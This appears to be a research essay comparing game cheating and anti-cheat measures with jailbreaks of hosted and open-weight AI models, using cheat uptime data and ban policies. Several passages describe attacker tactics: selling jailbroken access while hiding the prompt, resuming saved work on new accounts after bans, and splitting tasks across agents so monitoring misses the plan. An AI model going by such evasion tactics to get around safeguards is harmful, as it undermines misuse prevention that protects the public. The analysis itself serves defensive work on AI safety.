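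A cheat's subscription price also differs from FAR.AI's cost of finding a jailbreak because many customers share the cost of the cheat. A cheat that costs $50,000 a month to maintain can sell for $50 a month if it has 1,000 customers, so a defence may be expensive for the cheat's developer and still keep out few buyers. A jailbreak prompt is harder to sell this way because the first customer can copy it and post it on a forum. A seller can avoid that by running the jailbroken model as a service and hiding the prompt. The model's developer then has fewer accounts to watch and ban.

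### How often cheats stop working

Many sellers have a status page that shows whether each cheat works or is offline because of an update or a higher risk of detection. Collins and colleagues recorded these pages on nine sites for 37 days. In the table, uptime is the share of that period when a cheat was available, and rank 1 is the strongest defence.

| Game | Rank of defence | Where the anti-cheat system runs | Average uptime | Median uptime | Cheats followed |
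|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | Kernel, from start-up | 50.0% | 52.9% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 2 | Kernel | 69.8% | 85.3% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | Kernel | 87.7% | 100% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 4 | Kernel | 83.3% | 88.6% | 16 |
| The Finals | 5 | Kernel | 83.4% | 94.1% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | Ordinary program | 73.8% | 100% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 7 | Kernel | 77.2% | 97.1% | 25 |
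| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | Kernel | 72.4% | 100% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 (tied) | Ordinary program | 86.2% | 97.1% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | 9 (tied) | Ordinary program | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | Mostly on the server | 98.0% | 100% | 3 |

Cheats for better-defended games were offline more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between the strength of a game's defence and the uptime of its cheats. At the same monthly price, a Valorant cheat with average uptime costs 72% more for each day it works than a Counter-Strike 2 cheat.

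The relationship is weaker than that correlation suggests. Among the six games ranked third to eighth, the pattern is nearly reversed. Battlefield 2042 had the strongest defence and its cheats had the highest uptime, while Warzone had the weakest defence and its cheats had the lowest. The overall result therefore depends mostly on Valorant, Fortnite and three lightly defended games, and the data for two of those three cover only four cheats. Any game update can also move data around in memory and break a cheat by accident, so some of the differences may reflect how often companies updated their games.

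The averages also understate how well a customer could do by choosing the right cheat. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was available the whole time. Even in Valorant, where the average cheat was offline half the time, somebody with the right subscription might have cheated every day. But buyers could not have known in advance which cheat would last. The status pages also show only what the sellers claim, and when bans are delayed, a cheat may appear to work for days after the company has detected it.

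Uptime is the nearest counterpart in games to the lifetime of a jailbreak, but it combines how long a cheat lasts with how long its maker takes to repair it. If a cheat works for L days on average and each repair takes R days, then

uptime = L / (L + R)

An uptime of 50% could mean that a cheat works for a day and takes a day to repair, or that it works for a month and takes a month to repair. Events in The Finals give a rough idea of the repair time, R. Half of the cheats that the researchers were tracking for the game went offline within a day of one small update. A larger update a few days later mentioned changes to the anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline after it and returned two to seven days later. If such repairs were typical, the game's average uptime of 83.4% would imply that cheats worked for 10 to 35 days between repairs.

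These cheats stopped working sooner than many of the ChatGPT jailbreak prompts of 2023, but they did not go away. Their makers had paying customers and a reason to fix broken cheats within a week.

Koskinas explained in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that Riot Games releases no updates during its holiday break. Valorant had more cheaters during one such break, and their number fell quickly once work resumed. The rise may be partly because more people were playing over the holidays, but the episode suggests that even the strongest defence in the study needs constant maintenance.

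### Where the comparison with jailbreaks holds

Williams-King and colleagues compared safety fine-tuning with computer security in general. No published comparison of jailbreaks with game cheats is known, so the comparison in the table is an inference from how the systems work.

| | Online game | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine? | The player controls one copy, the company controls the server | The developer | The user |
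| Is the user the attacker? | Yes | Yes, in a jailbreak | Yes |
| When does a patch reach everyone? | When players next connect | At once, unless old versions stay available | Never, for existing copies |
| What does a ban cost? | Progress, purchases and sometimes use of the computer | The account | Nothing, because nobody can impose one |
| Is one success enough? | Rarely | Sometimes | The attacker can repeat it freely |

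A hosted model is like a game that runs on the server. The user sends text and gets text back, and has no copy of the model or its classifiers to take apart. Cheat makers, in contrast, have the game on their own computers and can study it for as long as they like. In *From Exploit to Enforcement*, Künstner, Olsen and Skejø-Andresen (2024) describe building a cheat for a Call of Duty game in one semester as a student project. They found that even a banned account could still download the updated game files.

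A cheater in an online game has to connect to the company's server to play against other people, so the company can refuse the connection. Someone running a downloaded model never needs to contact the developer again, so the model is more like a single-player offline game, where the maker can do almost nothing about cheats. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

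A developer that leaves dangerous biology out of a model's training data removes what an attacker wants to extract, much as the Valorant server withholds the positions of hidden opponents. But the server has to send honest players the positions of visible opponents, and an aimbot uses the same information. Similarly, programmers need a model that can find and repair flaws in software, and an attacker can use those answers too. Neither company can withhold this information without spoiling its product.

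In online game cheating, the attacker is the computer's own user. People usually want to remove a virus from their computer, but a cheater installs the hostile program on purpose and will switch off other protections if the program requires it. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* makes this point about cheats, and it applies equally to jailbreaks, though not to prompt injection.

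In an online game, other players see when someone's shots are suspiciously good and can report them. But a jailbroken conversation has no other participants, so the developer has to find it in the logs or learn about it from a researcher.

Companies that run online games or hosted models can update everybody quickly, because they can stop old versions from connecting. Fixes reach phones much more slowly. Android is built on Linux, and *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) found a median of 181 days between the publication of a Linux fix and its first release for Google's Pixel phones, across eight pairs of flaw and device.

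Some games go further and give each player a slightly different copy. In the method Collins and colleagues described in their talk, the company repeatedly changes where each copy stores its data and how it encrypts that data. Cheat makers then have to adapt the cheat to every copy or write one that finds the data by itself, which is harder. An AI company could perhaps do something similar by giving different accounts differently trained classifiers, so that a jailbreak prompt copied from a forum would work for some users but not others. Exact prompts rarely work on every model, but copies of one company's system would probably differ less than separate models do, and maintaining many versions would cost more. Varying the classifiers would also do little against attackers who adapt their own prompts.

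Valve's bans are permanent. In Counter-Strike 2, a banned player also loses access to the game's store and can no longer trade its items, according to the Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. A ban can therefore hurt a player with an expensive collection. Some companies also record the serial numbers of the cheater's computer parts and block the machine, though sellers offer tools to disguise these numbers.

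Bans are much less effective when new accounts are free. The maker of the shooter PUBG bans between 60,000 and 100,000 accounts a week, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG dev says it bans up to 100,000 accounts a week*, yet players still meet cheaters. The number of bans is a poor measure of who is ahead, because it rises both when detection improves and when more people cheat. Overwatch 2 makes new accounts harder to create by requiring a different phone number for each.

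Losing an account probably deters a jailbreaker less than a game cheater, because most AI accounts hold nothing as valuable as a collection of rare game items. An AI company can make a ban more serious by verifying identities, but it would find delayed bans harder to copy. A game company can let a detected cheater play for a few more days because the damage is a few spoiled matches, but an AI company that let a detected jailbreaker continue might be handing over instructions for a weapon. It could block the answer immediately and delay only the ban, but the attacker would learn from the refusal that the attempt had failed.

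Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, has tried deceiving cheaters with decoy characters. A model could give suspected attackers false answers instead of refusals, and a novice might not notice. But an honest chemist mistaken for an attacker could be hurt by a false answer, while the decoys don't harm honest players, who don't see them.

Jailbreaks differ most from cheats in whether one success is enough for the attacker. In *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Riot Games says it aims to make cheating so rare that most players seldom or never meet a cheater. It can meet that goal even if some people still cheat. According to GamesRadar+'s *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta*, Battlefield 6 had cheaters right after the first day of its public trial, even though its anti-cheat system blocked more than 330,000 players. This was embarrassing, but it didn't prevent the trial from continuing.

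A cheater wants a cheat that works every day, so any downtime is a loss, but an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer can wait. If jailbreaks were down as often as Valorant cheats, a criminal who relied on one every day would lose half their working time, while someone with a single question could come back when it worked again. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* is about how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a hosted model despite jailbreaks. The record of games is encouraging for preventing misuse that takes many sessions, but it is little help against a single catastrophic answer.

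Long tasks by AI agents fall between the two. Suppose a hacking task takes 200 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who needs only one step succeeds 99% of the time, but one who needs all 200 on the same account succeeds about 13% of the time. The second attacker, like a cheater in an online game, has to keep avoiding detection.

The attacker can improve these odds by saving their work. If they save after every 20 steps and can resume on a new account, they will finish the task and lose about two accounts on the way. They may also divide the task among several agents, which *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* counts as a kind of jailbreak, so that no single account shows the whole plan. To stop this, the developer has to link the accounts, for instance through payment details or similar patterns of requests. A cheater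 in an online game, however, can't finish a match from another account after the company removes them halfway through.
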